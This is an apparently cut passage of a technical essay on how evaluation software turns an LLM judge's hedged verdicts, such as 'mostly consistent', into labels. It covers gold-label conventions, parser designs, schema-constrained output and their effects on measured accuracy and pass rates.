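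The second premise seems to fail more often for some questions than for others. Models asked for a rating tend to give the top mark less often than people do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people gave SummEval summaries a 5 for consistency 89% of the time, while most of the models did so only about 30% of the time. So those models must have marked down roughly two-thirds or more of the summaries that people rated 5. Adding examples to the prompt brought the models' marks closer to people's. In the yes/no task, by contrast, ChatGPT gave a plain yes to over 95% of SummEval's consistent summaries.

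A "mostly" in reply to a yes/no question is therefore better evidence of an error than a 4 out of 5, but it is not conclusive. If nine in ten summaries in a dataset are consistent and the judge hedges on even a few percent of those, these hedges could outnumber the ones on inconsistent summaries.

### Matching the gold labels

A second argument for the strict rule is that it may match how the gold labels were made. The people who made them also came across summaries that were mostly right, and someone had to class each one as consistent or inconsistent. If those summaries were classed as inconsistent, a parser that puts "mostly consistent" anywhere else will create disagreements that have nothing to do with the judge's ability.

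Only some of the SummaC datasets started out with two classes, so Laban and colleagues had to convert the rest.

| Dataset | What people recorded | What SummaC counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | Which summaries of an article were correct | The correct ones |
| XSumFaith | Two kinds of hallucination | No hallucination of either kind |
| Polytope | Eight kinds of error, with severity | None of the five accuracy errors |
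| FactCC | One overall label | The label as it stood |
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | A 5 from every annotator |
| FRANK | Seven kinds of error | No error, according to a majority |

The SummEval conversion treats human scores as strict parsing treats a judge's verdicts, because it puts a summary with a 4 in the same class as one with a 1. Polytope's annotators recorded how serious each error was, but the conversion ignores this, so one minor accuracy error makes a summary inconsistent. In XSumFaith, a summary is also inconsistent if it adds a true fact from outside the article. Laban and colleagues justify this by saying that when summarisers of the time added information from outside the article, it was mostly wrong.

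Instructions to annotators can have the same effect without any conversion. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked crowd workers to choose between two labels and told them that "any inaccuracies" made a text inconsistent. A worker who thought a text was 90% right had to label it inconsistent. Workers rated their confidence separately, from 1 to 5, so they could express doubt without changing the label.

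This argument is strong when a hedge expresses degree but less clear when it expresses doubt. Doubt about a summary is more like a split between annotators than a rating of 4, and the datasets treat splits differently. FRANK labels a summary consistent if two of its three annotators find no error and the third finds one, while in SummEval a single rating of 4 is enough to make a summary inconsistent. To follow the gold labels exactly, an evaluator would therefore need one rule for "most of it is supported" and another for "I think it is supported", and the second rule would vary by dataset.

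The labels may also differ from the published description of how ratings were converted. *TRUE* and *SummaC* describe the same rule for SummEval, but the share of consistent summaries is 81.6% in *TRUE* and 90.6% in *SummaC*. *SummaC* includes 1,700 summaries and *TRUE* 1,600, but if the extra 100 were all consistent, *TRUE*'s share would rise only to about 83%. *SummaC*'s figure is harder to reconcile with the rule. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that people gave a 5 in 89% of individual ratings. If that is right, at most about 90% of the summaries can have received a 5 from every annotator, and the true share is probably well below that. *SummaC*'s labels may be more lenient than their description, in which case strict parsing was stricter than the gold labels on this part of Luo and colleagues' test.

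A verdict can match the gold label and still be wrong, because some gold labels are wrong. Nahum and colleagues re-examined a sample of 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in each sample were wrong. The error rate was 17% in the dataset that XSumFaith comes from. XSumFaith is the only one of SummaC's six datasets where ChatGPT rejected many summaries labeled consistent, and some of those rejections may have been right.

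### The cost of a missed error

A third argument, which does not depend on what "mostly" means, concerns the use of judges as filters. Evaluators often use a judge to decide which summaries to publish or which texts to train a model on, and *TRUE* gives this use as one reason for having two labels. A filter has to keep or discard each item. If publishing a false claim does more harm than discarding a good summary, it makes sense to discard doubtful summaries.

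The evaluator can work out how much doubt is enough. Let p be the share of hedged summaries that really are inconsistent. Counting a hedge as a no is the cheaper policy when

p × cost of a missed error > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, strict parsing can be the right policy whenever more than 10% of hedged summaries contain a real error, even if most hedges come from omissions or cautious wording.

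Some evidence suggests that readers tend to overlook errors, which is a reason to take a hint of one seriously. In Nahum and colleagues' study, two experts labelled the disputed items separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had spotted something the other had missed. Crowd workers did much worse. Of the texts that three workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* describes a similar problem in another benchmark, AggreFact. In more than 7% of the samples the researchers examined, GPT-4's explanations led them to errors that annotators had missed.

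But people also see errors that are not there. Of the labels that Nahum and colleagues corrected, 58% changed from inconsistent to consistent. In one case, the original annotators had rejected the generated text "She is the nominee in 2016", although the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. A filter that discards every questionable item will discard some good ones like this, and that loss matters more if good items are scarce.

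The argument is also narrower than the other two, because it applies to filtering and not to measurement. Caution doesn't help an evaluator measure what share of a system's summaries are consistent, because a false alarm distorts that share as much as a missed error does, in the opposite direction. Strict parsing makes the system look worse whenever some of the hedged summaries are consistent.

Missed errors also differ in severity, but strict parsing treats them all alike. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does the same. The wrong repair cost in the library summary and a slip in verb tense both produce a no. *TRUE* defended coarse labels partly on the grounds that models that write text from a source were still at an early stage in 2022. Machine translation research had adopted finer labels only after years of progress, when coarse ones could no longer distinguish between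 systems. This defence weakens as the models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be small.

### When the label names a harm

Strict parsing accepts only an unqualified positive. This is cautious when the label is "consistent", because that is the good outcome, but lax when the label names something bad. Suppose an evaluator asks a judge whether a used-car advert is deceptive. The advert gives the correct mileage but claims one previous owner when there were three, and the judge answers "partially deceptive". A strict parser records "not deceptive", so the advert passes despite the false claim.

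The reversal comes from how the two labels are defined. A summary counts as consistent only if it is fully supported, so "mostly" is not enough, whereas an advert usually counts as deceptive if it makes one deceptive claim, so "partially" is enough. The wording of the rule is the only reason to read "partially" as a no here, and a yes is also the better reading if missing a deceptive advert is worse than checking an honest one.

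An evaluator could ask about the same library summary in two ways, and a judge that found the same wrong figure both times would end up with opposite results.

| Question | Verdict | Parser's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary consistent? | "Mostly consistent" | No | Error caught |
| Is the summary inconsistent? | "Partially inconsistent" | No | Error missed |
| Is the advert deceptive? | "Partially deceptive" | No | Deception missed |

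Researchers disagree about which class is the positive one. *SummaC* lists consistent summaries as positive. *TRUE* measures how well a method detects inconsistent texts, and Haldar and Hockenmaier give inconsistent summaries the label 1. Luo and colleagues treat consistent summaries as positive in their table of datasets, but when they discuss their results, they use "positive recall" for the share of inconsistent summaries that the judge caught. Two programmers told to count only unqualified positives could therefore easily write parsers that treat the same hedge in opposite ways.

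A rule based on what the judge found is safer. Any verdict that reports an unsupported claim in a summary counts as inconsistent, and any verdict that reports a deceptive claim in an advert counts as deceptive. Each rule gives the same label however the evaluator phrases the question. The summary rule would not reject the summary about Paul Merson, because the judge complained only about what the summary left out.

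## How software turns a judge's text into a label

An evaluator who adopts Luo and colleagues' strict rule can still get lenient results if the software doesn't implement it. The simplest parsers look for the word "consistent", so they label "mostly consistent" as consistent.

### Four replies through six methods

Suppose a judge assesses four summaries and replies "consistent", "inconsistent", "mostly consistent" and "not fully consistent". Software that searches for the letters "consistent" finds them in all four replies and labels each one a yes. It can correct the label for "inconsistent" by searching for that word first or by requiring word boundaries, which means that no letter may come directly before or after the match. Either repair still leaves the two qualified replies labeled as yeses. The error on "not fully consistent" is worse because that reply plainly means no.

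Longer replies often contain both keywords, "consistent" and "inconsistent", so the parser must take either the first match or the last. The last match is normally better because judges usually give their reasoning before their verdict. It gives the right label for "The cost looked inconsistent at first, but the summary is consistent", but the wrong one for "The cost is inconsistent with the article, but the rest is consistent."

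If the judge gives its verdict in a fixed answer field, the parser doesn't have to search the reasoning for it. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses such a field. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the default prompt has the judge end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The parser takes the last grade, partly because the text under assessment might contain "GRADE: C" and the judge might repeat it while reasoning. It also ignores words such as "downgrade:". The judge can still hedge inside the field, for example by writing "VERDICT: mostly consistent". A parser that accepts only two exact values can't read that verdict, while one that searches the field for the keyword "consistent" counts it as a yes.

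Schema-constrained output prevents this by restricting what the judge can write. The evaluator supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, which might require a verdict field to contain either "consistent" or "inconsistent". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software blocks every token that would break the schema. The judge therefore cannot give either qualified reply and must write one of the two words.

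Finally, a second model can read the reply. It can understand "not fully consistent", and the evaluator can tell it how to label hedges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses a second model only for replies that text patterns cannot parse. If the patterns were loose, this setup would miss hedges, because a keyword match would label "mostly consistent" before the second model saw it.

| Method | "consistent" | "inconsistent" | "mostly consistent" | "not fully consistent" |
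|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "consistent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for "inconsistent" first, or whole words | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First or last whole-word match | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed field, two exact values | Yes | No | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Fixed field, anything but "consistent" is a no | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schema with two values | Yes | No | Judge must pick | Judge must pick |
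| Second model told to flag hedges | Yes | No | Hedge | No |

Only one method in the table uses strict parsing, and it does so through an explicit default. The method in the last row depends on the reader following its instructions, which the evaluator would need to check.

### A parser with six levels

Published parsers often combine several of these methods. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether a student's answer to a problem was correct. The judges either gave a quick verdict of at most ten tokens or reasoned at length and put the verdict in a box. The same parser handled both formats. It tries six rules in order and stops at the first that matches. If that rule matches more than once, the last match counts. The table traces the reply "The solution is partially correct" through the rules.

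| Level | What the parser looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" in a box | No match |
| 2 | Either word in bold | No match |
| 3 | A label such as "verdict:" or "the answer is" | No match |
| 4 | A reply, first line or first word that begins with either word | No match |
| 5 | A sentence pattern such as "the solution is ..." | "Correct" if the pattern allows a word in between, otherwise no match |
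| 6 | The last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text | "Correct" |

The software labels the hedge "Correct" whether it matches at level 5 or level 6. This is inferred from the published rules, not tested, and the code may contain exceptions that the description omits. The same rules would also label "The solution is not correct" as "Correct" and "The solution is partially incorrect" as "Incorrect".

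The parser guards well against reading "incorrect" as "correct", because level 6 skips any "correct" that follows "in". It has no similar guard for "partially correct" or "not correct". The risk of misreading these is probably greatest for the ten-token verdicts, where levels 4 to 6 produce most of the labels. With long reasoning, the parser takes most verdicts from the box.

Laddha and colleagues also report how often each judge returned a readable verdict. Phi-4, the most accurate judge, did so 99.98% of the time with ten tokens. That figure doesn't measure how often Phi-4 hedged, because the parser would count "partially correct" as readable.

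If no rule matches the judge's text, the software labels the verdict "Undefined". An undefined verdict still counts in the total, so it lowers the judge's accuracy as much as a wrong one does. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small judge, scored 76.4% after long reasoning, with 95.3% of its replies readable. Its accuracy on the readable replies alone was 80.1%.

### 190 correct, 0 incorrect

The substring fault is easy to make in practice. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave one of four verdicts on each answer: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run on a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B produced these counts:

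| Verdict | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

In the same run, the model's initial accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, came out at 100%, which is not believable for a model of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil had also read transcripts in which it settled on a wrong answer, so they knew the number of wrong answers could not be zero. Their parser checked the verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", so it also counted "INCORRECT" verdicts as correct. They changed it to match whole words and to check for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the model's transcripts, they only had to rerun the judge, which took minutes, and not the model, which took hours.

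A check for impossible counts is easy to run, but it catches only obvious errors. If a judge hedged on 4% of summaries and a parser counted each hedge as a yes, the totals would look normal. The evaluator would have to read the replies to notice the mistake.

Aamir and Bin Adil found a related problem when they compared the judge with plain keyword grading of the models' answers. A model that gave way might write, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus." If the right answer is Mars, a search for "Mars" marks this as correct. As with "not fully consistent", the keyword is there, but the words around it reverse its meaning. Keyword grading put the rates at which the two models gave way about 18 and 24 percentage points too low.

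Loose matching does not always affect the results. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) added up the probabilities that judges assigned to yes tokens and to no tokens. For Gemma 3, a rule that accepted any token starting with "no" matched 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". Yet replacing that kind of rule with exact matching changed the results by at most 0.0011 on a 0-to-1 measure, presumably because the stray tokens had almost no probability at that position. Evaluators can check whether a matching rule matters by running both loose and exact matching.

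### Unreadable text and schemas

Some replies contain no verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked judges to compare two answers to the same prompt and return A, B or tie, and repeated each comparison ten times. In a pilot with 80 prompts, the judges replied in free text. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unreadable, compared with roughly none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

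The replies were unreadable because they hit a limit of 4,096 tokens and were cut off before the verdict at the end, not because the judge hedged. An explanation for such a comparison normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the extra length to repetition loops, in which a model writes the same passage repeatedly, and blames the very small reasoning budget of 128 tokens that he had set for this judge. The 24% therefore reflects an unusual configuration rather than the model's normal behaviour. Most items still had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of items, but Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts behind them.

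For the main study, Ayyagari used schema-constrained output or an equivalent tool call, with the explanation first and the verdict after it. At least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts on each benchmark were then valid. Gemini's reasoning budget stayed at 128, so a larger budget cannot explain the improvement. It is less clear why the schema helped. A loop inside the explanation field would still have hit the limit, and Ayyagari suggests that the constraint also steered the model away from looping.

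*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models were unreadable because the models had used up their short token limits on reasoning. The study then let the models finish and extracted the choice in a separate schema-constrained call, with one follow-up question if that failed. This raised the share of readable answers to between 96% and 100% for every affected model. Sometimes asking again is enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), 11 of 6,204 replies arrived empty or truncated, and all 11 were valid on a second request.

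Structured output is not always easier for software to parse. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) asked judges for JSON in the prompt and found that most included JSON somewhere in their replies, but few returned only JSON. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left off a closing bracket or put stray spaces inside the verdict. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), where eight models approved or denied requests, a parser extracted a decision from every free-text reply but from only 96% of the JSON replies.

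Schemas may also affect accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that open models were at least as accurate with an enforced format as without one when the prompt and requested format stayed the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two findings may be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee applies to an answer that follows fixed reasoning, and they acknowledge that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt. Letting the judge reason freely and constraining only its verdict therefore looks safer, but an evaluator should compare both versions against gold labels.

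### What a two-value schema hides

Ayyagari's schema kept "tie" as an option, so a judge could still output it when two answers seemed equally good. A schema that allows only "yes" and "no" gives a consistency judge no equivalent option. Every output is valid and free of hedges, but the causes of hedging remain, such as a smudged figure, a vague question or a minor omission.

The arithmetic of constrained output shows what happens to the hedge. After blocking the forbidden tokens, the software rescales the probabilities of the permitted ones so that they add up to 1:

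new probability = old probability / total probability of the permitted tokens.

Suppose a judge's verdict on the library summary would begin with "mostly" with probability 0.70, "yes" with 0.20 and "no" with 0.10. The schema blocks "mostly", so the probability of "yes" becomes 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, and that of "no" becomes 0.33. If the software picks the most likely token, the summary with the wrong repair cost gets a yes. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were swapped, the same hedge would become a no. A two-value schema therefore applies neither strict nor lenient parsing, since each hedge becomes whichever of the two answers is more probable.

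Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee is also based on this formula. The denominator is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of the right answer, provided that the schema permits that answer. If the gold label is "partially met" and the schema lacks that value, the judge cannot be right.

A valid label also doesn't show that the judge had grounds for it. *ClaimDB* (2026) uses three verdicts (entailed, contradicted and not enough information) and points out that a model restricted to them always returns a usable label. Random guesses would be right about a third of the time, or about half the time with two labels. An explanation field before the verdict recovers some of the lost information, since a judge that must choose "consistent" may still write that one figure was unclear. Adding a middle label to the prompt can also help, but it can change the judge's other answers.

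### Strict about format or about meaning

In evaluation software, "strict" often refers to where an answer must appear in the text, not to how hedged it is. In an example from the *scoring and metrics* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a program that tests language models, the "strict-match" setting accepts a number only after the words "The answer is". In XTuner, a toolkit for training models, "strict" requires the number to follow four hash signs, while "flexible" takes the last number in the text.

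A parser can be strict about its output format but lenient about hedged verdicts. Drupal, a web publishing project, documents a grader that asks a judge to answer 0 or 1 on whether a reply's claims are supported, then converts whatever the judge returns to one of those two values. A hedged 0.9 becomes 1 and counts as a yes.

The opposite mistake does more damage. A parser that records a no whenever it fails to find a clean yes will count hedges as no, as intended, but it will also count every reply that ran out of tokens as no. Suppose 24% of a consistency judge's replies were unreadable, as in Ayyagari, and 90% of its readable verdicts were yes. The token limit would lower the reported share of consistent summaries from 90% to 68%.

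Some parsers record unusable verdicts separately. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) classes missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid and does not try to infer one from the surrounding text. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) uses "Partial" for answers that omit essential points and "Error" for unreadable output from the judge. Inspect treats a failure differently depending on which model caused it. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer in the wrong format from the model under test is incorrect, because following the format was part of the task. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the item unscored, excludes it from the total, and logs the judge's text and the number of such items.

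Leaving out unreadable verdicts is reasonable when they are rare and unrelated to the quality of the summaries. If they are concentrated on certain items, as Ayyagari's were, the remaining items may not be representative, and asking the judge again is better.

### A parser specification

A parser for yes/no judgements of consistency could follow these rules:

1. Save the judge's full reply before parsing it, along with the prompt, the model version and whether the reply hit the token limit. Never overwrite this record.
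2. Read only the verdict field. If there are several, take the last. Ignore capitals, spaces and formatting marks, then compare the whole field with a written list of phrases.
3. Assign one of five categories: yes, no, hedge, abstention or unreadable. "Consistent" is a yes, "inconsistent" and "not fully consistent" are noes, and "mostly consistent" is a hedge. A phrase that is not on the list is unreadable until a second model or a person has classified it.
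4. Ask the judge again if a reply is empty or truncated, and keep both replies.
5. Convert hedges to labels in a separate step with a named setting, such as "strict" or "half credit", so that anyone can recompute the score under another rule without running the judge again.
6. Record which method produced each label, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* does, and report the number of hedges, abstentions and unreadable replies beside the score.
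7. Before the full run, test the parser on the four replies above, on a reply that contains both keywords and on a truncated one. Afterwards, look for impossible counts and read a sample of the saved replies from each category.

For the library summary, the log would contain the raw verdict "mostly consistent", the category "hedge", the method "phrase list", the setting "strict" and the label "no".

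## How the treatment of hedged verdicts changes measured accuracy

When an evaluator rescores saved verdicts under another rule, the change in the judge's accuracy depends on how often the judge hedges on consistent items and how often on inconsistent ones. The change in plain accuracy also depends on the proportion of items in each class.

### Two hedge rates

Consider an invented judge that gives these verdicts:

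| Gold label | Yes | Hedge | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Inconsistent | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Under strict parsing, the judge correctly labels 85% of the consistent items and 60% of the inconsistent ones. Lenient parsing raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 40%.

Let hC be the hedge rate on consistent items and hI the hedge rate on inconsistent items. Moving from lenient to strict parsing lowers recall on consistent items by hC and raises recall on inconsistent items by hI. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls, so

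strict − lenient balanced accuracy = (hI − hC) / 2.

For the invented judge, this is (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5 points, the gap between 72.5% accuracy under strict parsing and 65% under lenient parsing. Strict parsing gives higher accuracy whenever the judge hedges at a higher rate on inconsistent items than on consistent ones, which is expected if its hedges are mostly responses to real errors.

Plain accuracy weights each recall by the size of its class. If θ is again the true share of consistent items,

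strict − lenient accuracy = (1 − θ) × hI − θ × hC.

This is positive when more than half of all hedged items are inconsistent. The earlier rule for filters gives the same condition when both kinds of error are weighted equally.

A judge can meet one condition and fail the other. In the SummaC test sets, Laban and colleagues count 90.6% of the SummEval summaries as consistent but only 6.6% of the Polytope summaries. Suppose the invented judge assessed 1,000 summaries with the SummEval mix. It would hedge on about 45 of the 906 consistent summaries and 19 of the 94 inconsistent ones. Strict parsing would get the 45 wrong and the 19 right, so accuracy would be 2.65 points lower than under lenient parsing. With the Polytope mix, the same judge would hedge on about 3 consistent summaries and 187 inconsistent ones, and strict parsing would raise accuracy by 18.35 points. The two parsing methods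 would give this judge equal accuracy on a dataset in which 80% of the summaries are consistent.

| Treatment of hedges | Recall on consistent | Recall on inconsistent | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, SummEval mix | Accuracy, Polytope mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 82.65% | 61.65% |
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85.30% | 43.30% |
| Half credit | 87.5% | 50% | 68.75% | 83.98% | 52.48% |
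| Set aside | 89.5% | 50% | 69.7% | 86.30% | 53.06% |
| Always an error | 85% | 40% | 62.5% | 80.77% | 42.97% |

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the class mix, but it can depend heavily on a few items. Only about 42 of Polytope's 634 test summaries are consistent. If the judge hedged on one of them instead of saying yes, its balanced accuracy under strict parsing would fall by 1.2 points.

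By the same formula, lenient parsing could have raised ChatGPT's 2023 balanced accuracy by at most 2.5 points on the five datasets where ChatGPT hedged on fewer than 5% of the consistent summaries, but could have lowered it by much more.

These effects can be large in medical tests. *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test* reclassified the equivocal results in six studies of measles antibody tests, where 2% to 30% of samples were equivocal. Counting those results as positive raised recall on samples with antibodies by up to 35.3 percentage points, and counting them as negative raised recall on samples without antibodies by up to 36.5 points.

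### Two cut-offs on one curve

The verdicts "no", "mostly consistent" and "yes" form an ordered scale. Strict parsing puts the cut-off above the hedge, and lenient parsing puts it below. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has one point for each cut-off. It plots recall on consistent items (vertical axis) against the share of inconsistent items that the judge wrongly accepts (horizontal axis), which is 1 minus recall on inconsistent items. A perfect judge would reach the top left corner. According to *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, straight sloping lines join the points when the categories are ordered.

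The invented judge's strict point is 40% across and 85% up, and its lenient point is 60% across and 90% up. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. Collot and colleagues point out that a point's height above the diagonal equals Youden's J, which is the sum of the two recalls minus 1. J is 0.45 at the strict point and 0.30 at the lenient one. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information.

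A team that switched from lenient to strict parsing could therefore report a rise in balanced accuracy from 65% to 72.5% without changing the judge. The labels would be more useful, but the judge would be no better at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. Giving half credit for each hedge produces a score midway between the lenient and strict scores, because it equals the average score from deciding each hedge by coin toss.

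This judge hedges on 20% of inconsistent items and 5% of consistent ones, and it answers no on 40% and 10% respectively. Both responses are four times as common on inconsistent items, so a hedge is exactly as strong evidence of inconsistency as a plain no, and strict parsing loses no information by merging them. Lenient parsing does no better than taking the strict labels and changing a random third of the noes to yeses. If hedges were weaker evidence than noes, the lenient point would lie above the line from the strict point to the top right corner, and merging would lose information.

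When two judges are scored at different cut-offs, the worse one can get the higher score. Suppose a second judge returns yes for 85% of consistent items and 35% of inconsistent ones, and a hedged verdict for 7% and 20% respectively. Its balanced accuracy is 75% under strict parsing and 68.5% under lenient parsing, higher than the invented judge's under either rule. But if its developers parse leniently and the invented judge's developers parse strictly, the published scores will be 68.5% for the second judge and 72.5% for the invented one.

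Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove a similar result for two other measures: how often a judge keeps its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning, and how often it changes its verdict when an edit alters the meaning. A judge can look more sensitive to altered meaning than another at its default setting and still be worse at every matched setting. They instead ask every judge for a graded score and apply the cut-off themselves. Across seven judges, with cut-offs set so that verdicts stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits, verdicts changed after only about 32% of the edits that altered the meaning. A judge that uses only a few grades gives this method only a few points to compare.

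Re-parsing saved verdicts changes only the cut-off, but changing the model's settings may also change other things. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes only the cut-off. Three small models answered factual questions in 168,000 trials, and their confidence in each answer served as the scale. Raising the temperature moved the cut-off, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve by between 0.07 and 0.15, even as the models answered fewer questions correctly. These models were answering questions, not judging texts, but the result is a good reason to change the parser and the temperature in separate experiments.

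Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off with the highest J on the curve, using labelled data separate from the data used to score the judge. This cut-off suits comparisons between systems, but filters may need a stricter one under the cost rule.

### What setting hedges aside hides

Setting the hedges aside gives the invented judge a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which is lower than its strict score but still flattering. The result has a false positive rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 89.5%, while the judge's ROC curve reaches a true positive rate of only 87.5% at the same false positive rate. No rule for labelling every item from these three verdicts could achieve that result.

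Excluding the hedged items has the same effect as assuming that the judge would have been as accurate on them as on the other items of the same class. This assumption favors the judge if it hedges on the hard items. With the SummEval mix, excluding them gives an accuracy of 86.3%, the highest of any treatment.

Excluding hedged verdicts also leaves the evaluator with fewer items. The invented judge gives a plain verdict on 95% of consistent items and 80% of inconsistent ones, so its coverage is 93.6% with the SummEval mix and 81.0% with the Polytope mix. The excluded items are disproportionately inconsistent ones, which the evaluator most wants to catch.

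Forensic science provides a real example that has long been debated. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) had 228 firearm examiners make 1,811 comparisons of fired cartridge cases. The examiners could decide that two cases came from the same gun, came from different guns, or that the evidence was inconclusive. They called 6.5% of the same-gun comparisons inconclusive, and 35.9% of the different-gun comparisons. The examiners correctly identified 99.1% of the different-gun comparisons if inconclusive decisions are excluded, but only 63.5% if they are included in the total.

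The rules for judges can also be applied to their counts, with "same gun" as the positive answer. Balanced accuracy is 96.4% if inconclusive decisions are treated as "different gun", 81.7% if they are treated as "same gun", and 99.5% if they are left out, which leaves only 79% of the comparisons.

Guyll and colleagues give a more extreme example of how excluding inconclusive results can hide differences between techniques. One technique correctly identifies 100 of 100 same-source pairs, while another identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. If the inconclusive results are left out, both score 100%. They consider exclusion useful when studies differ greatly in difficulty and the aim is to compare the examiners' skill, and they recommend reporting results both with and without the inconclusive ones.

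An inconclusive decision raised the odds that the cartridge cases came from different guns by a factor of about 5.6, although some of this may reflect policy, since some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a match on fine marks alone. Similarly, a hedge from the invented judge raises the odds that a summary is inconsistent by a factor of 4. The share of its hedged summaries that are inconsistent depends on the class mix, and would be 29% with the SummEval mix and 98% with the Polytope mix.

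Medical researchers disagree about what to do instead of excluding such results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting every indeterminate result as an error, whichever class the patient belongs to. This prevents hedging from raising a test's measured accuracy, and it gives the invented judge 62.5%. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on the problem and warn that this rule can itself produce substantially biased estimates. The resulting score seems best treated as a lower bound. No parser could produce it, because the evaluator has to know the gold label before deciding which way to count the hedge.

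Stahlmann and colleagues also describe a simple six-cell table for reporting the results, with positive, inconclusive and negative results for each true class. The invented judge's table has this layout, though a table for a real judge should give counts. A reader can use those six numbers to calculate the score under any of the rules.

### The system's pass rate

The two recalls also determine the system's pass rate, the share of its outputs that the judge labels consistent. For the invented judge, the earlier formula gives an expected pass rate of 0.85θ + 0.40(1 − θ) under strict parsing and 0.90θ + 0.60(1 − θ) under lenient parsing.

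| Treatment of hedges | True share 50% | True share 80% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 62.5% | 76.0% | 80.5% |
| Lenient | 75.0% | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Half credit | 68.8% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| Set aside | 71.4% | 82.6% | 86.1% |

Every rule overstates the weakest system's quality and understates the strongest's. Strict parsing gives the judge its best balanced accuracy, but when the true share is 90%, its pass rate is the furthest from that share. Half credit gives the exact share at 80%, but only because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel there. An evaluator who adopted half credit because of that match would get a biased figure for a system with a different true share.

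Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between two systems equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. An improvement from 80% to 90% therefore appears as 4.5 points under strict parsing and 3 points under lenient parsing. The rule that gives a worse estimate of a good system's quality can thus be better at detecting that the system has improved.

### Correcting the pass rate

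Solving the pass-rate formula for θ removes the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges:

corrected share = (pass rate + recall on inconsistent − 1) / (recall on consistent + recall on inconsistent − 1).

For the system whose true share is 90%, strict parsing gives (0.805 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.90. Lenient parsing gives (0.87 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. When the recalls are known, the choice between strict and lenient parsing no longer biases the result.

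But the recalls and the pass rate must come from the same parser. If a team measured its judge's recalls under lenient parsing and later switched to strict parsing without measuring them again, the formula would turn the 80.5% pass rate into 68%. The opposite mistake would give 104%, which is easier to notice because a rate can't exceed 100%.

Setting hedges aside causes a different problem: even with matching recalls, the correction gives 91.4% instead of 90%. The 91.4% is the true share among only the summaries that the judge gave a plain verdict, and these are slightly better than the full set.

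In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the recalls from a calibration set, a sample with gold labels, and this adds uncertainty. Let A be the pass rate on n summaries, rC and rI the recalls on consistent and inconsistent items, and mC and mI the numbers of calibration items in each class. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as approximately

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − θ)² × rI(1 − rI)/mI + θ² × rC(1 − rC)/mC] / (rC + rI − 1)².

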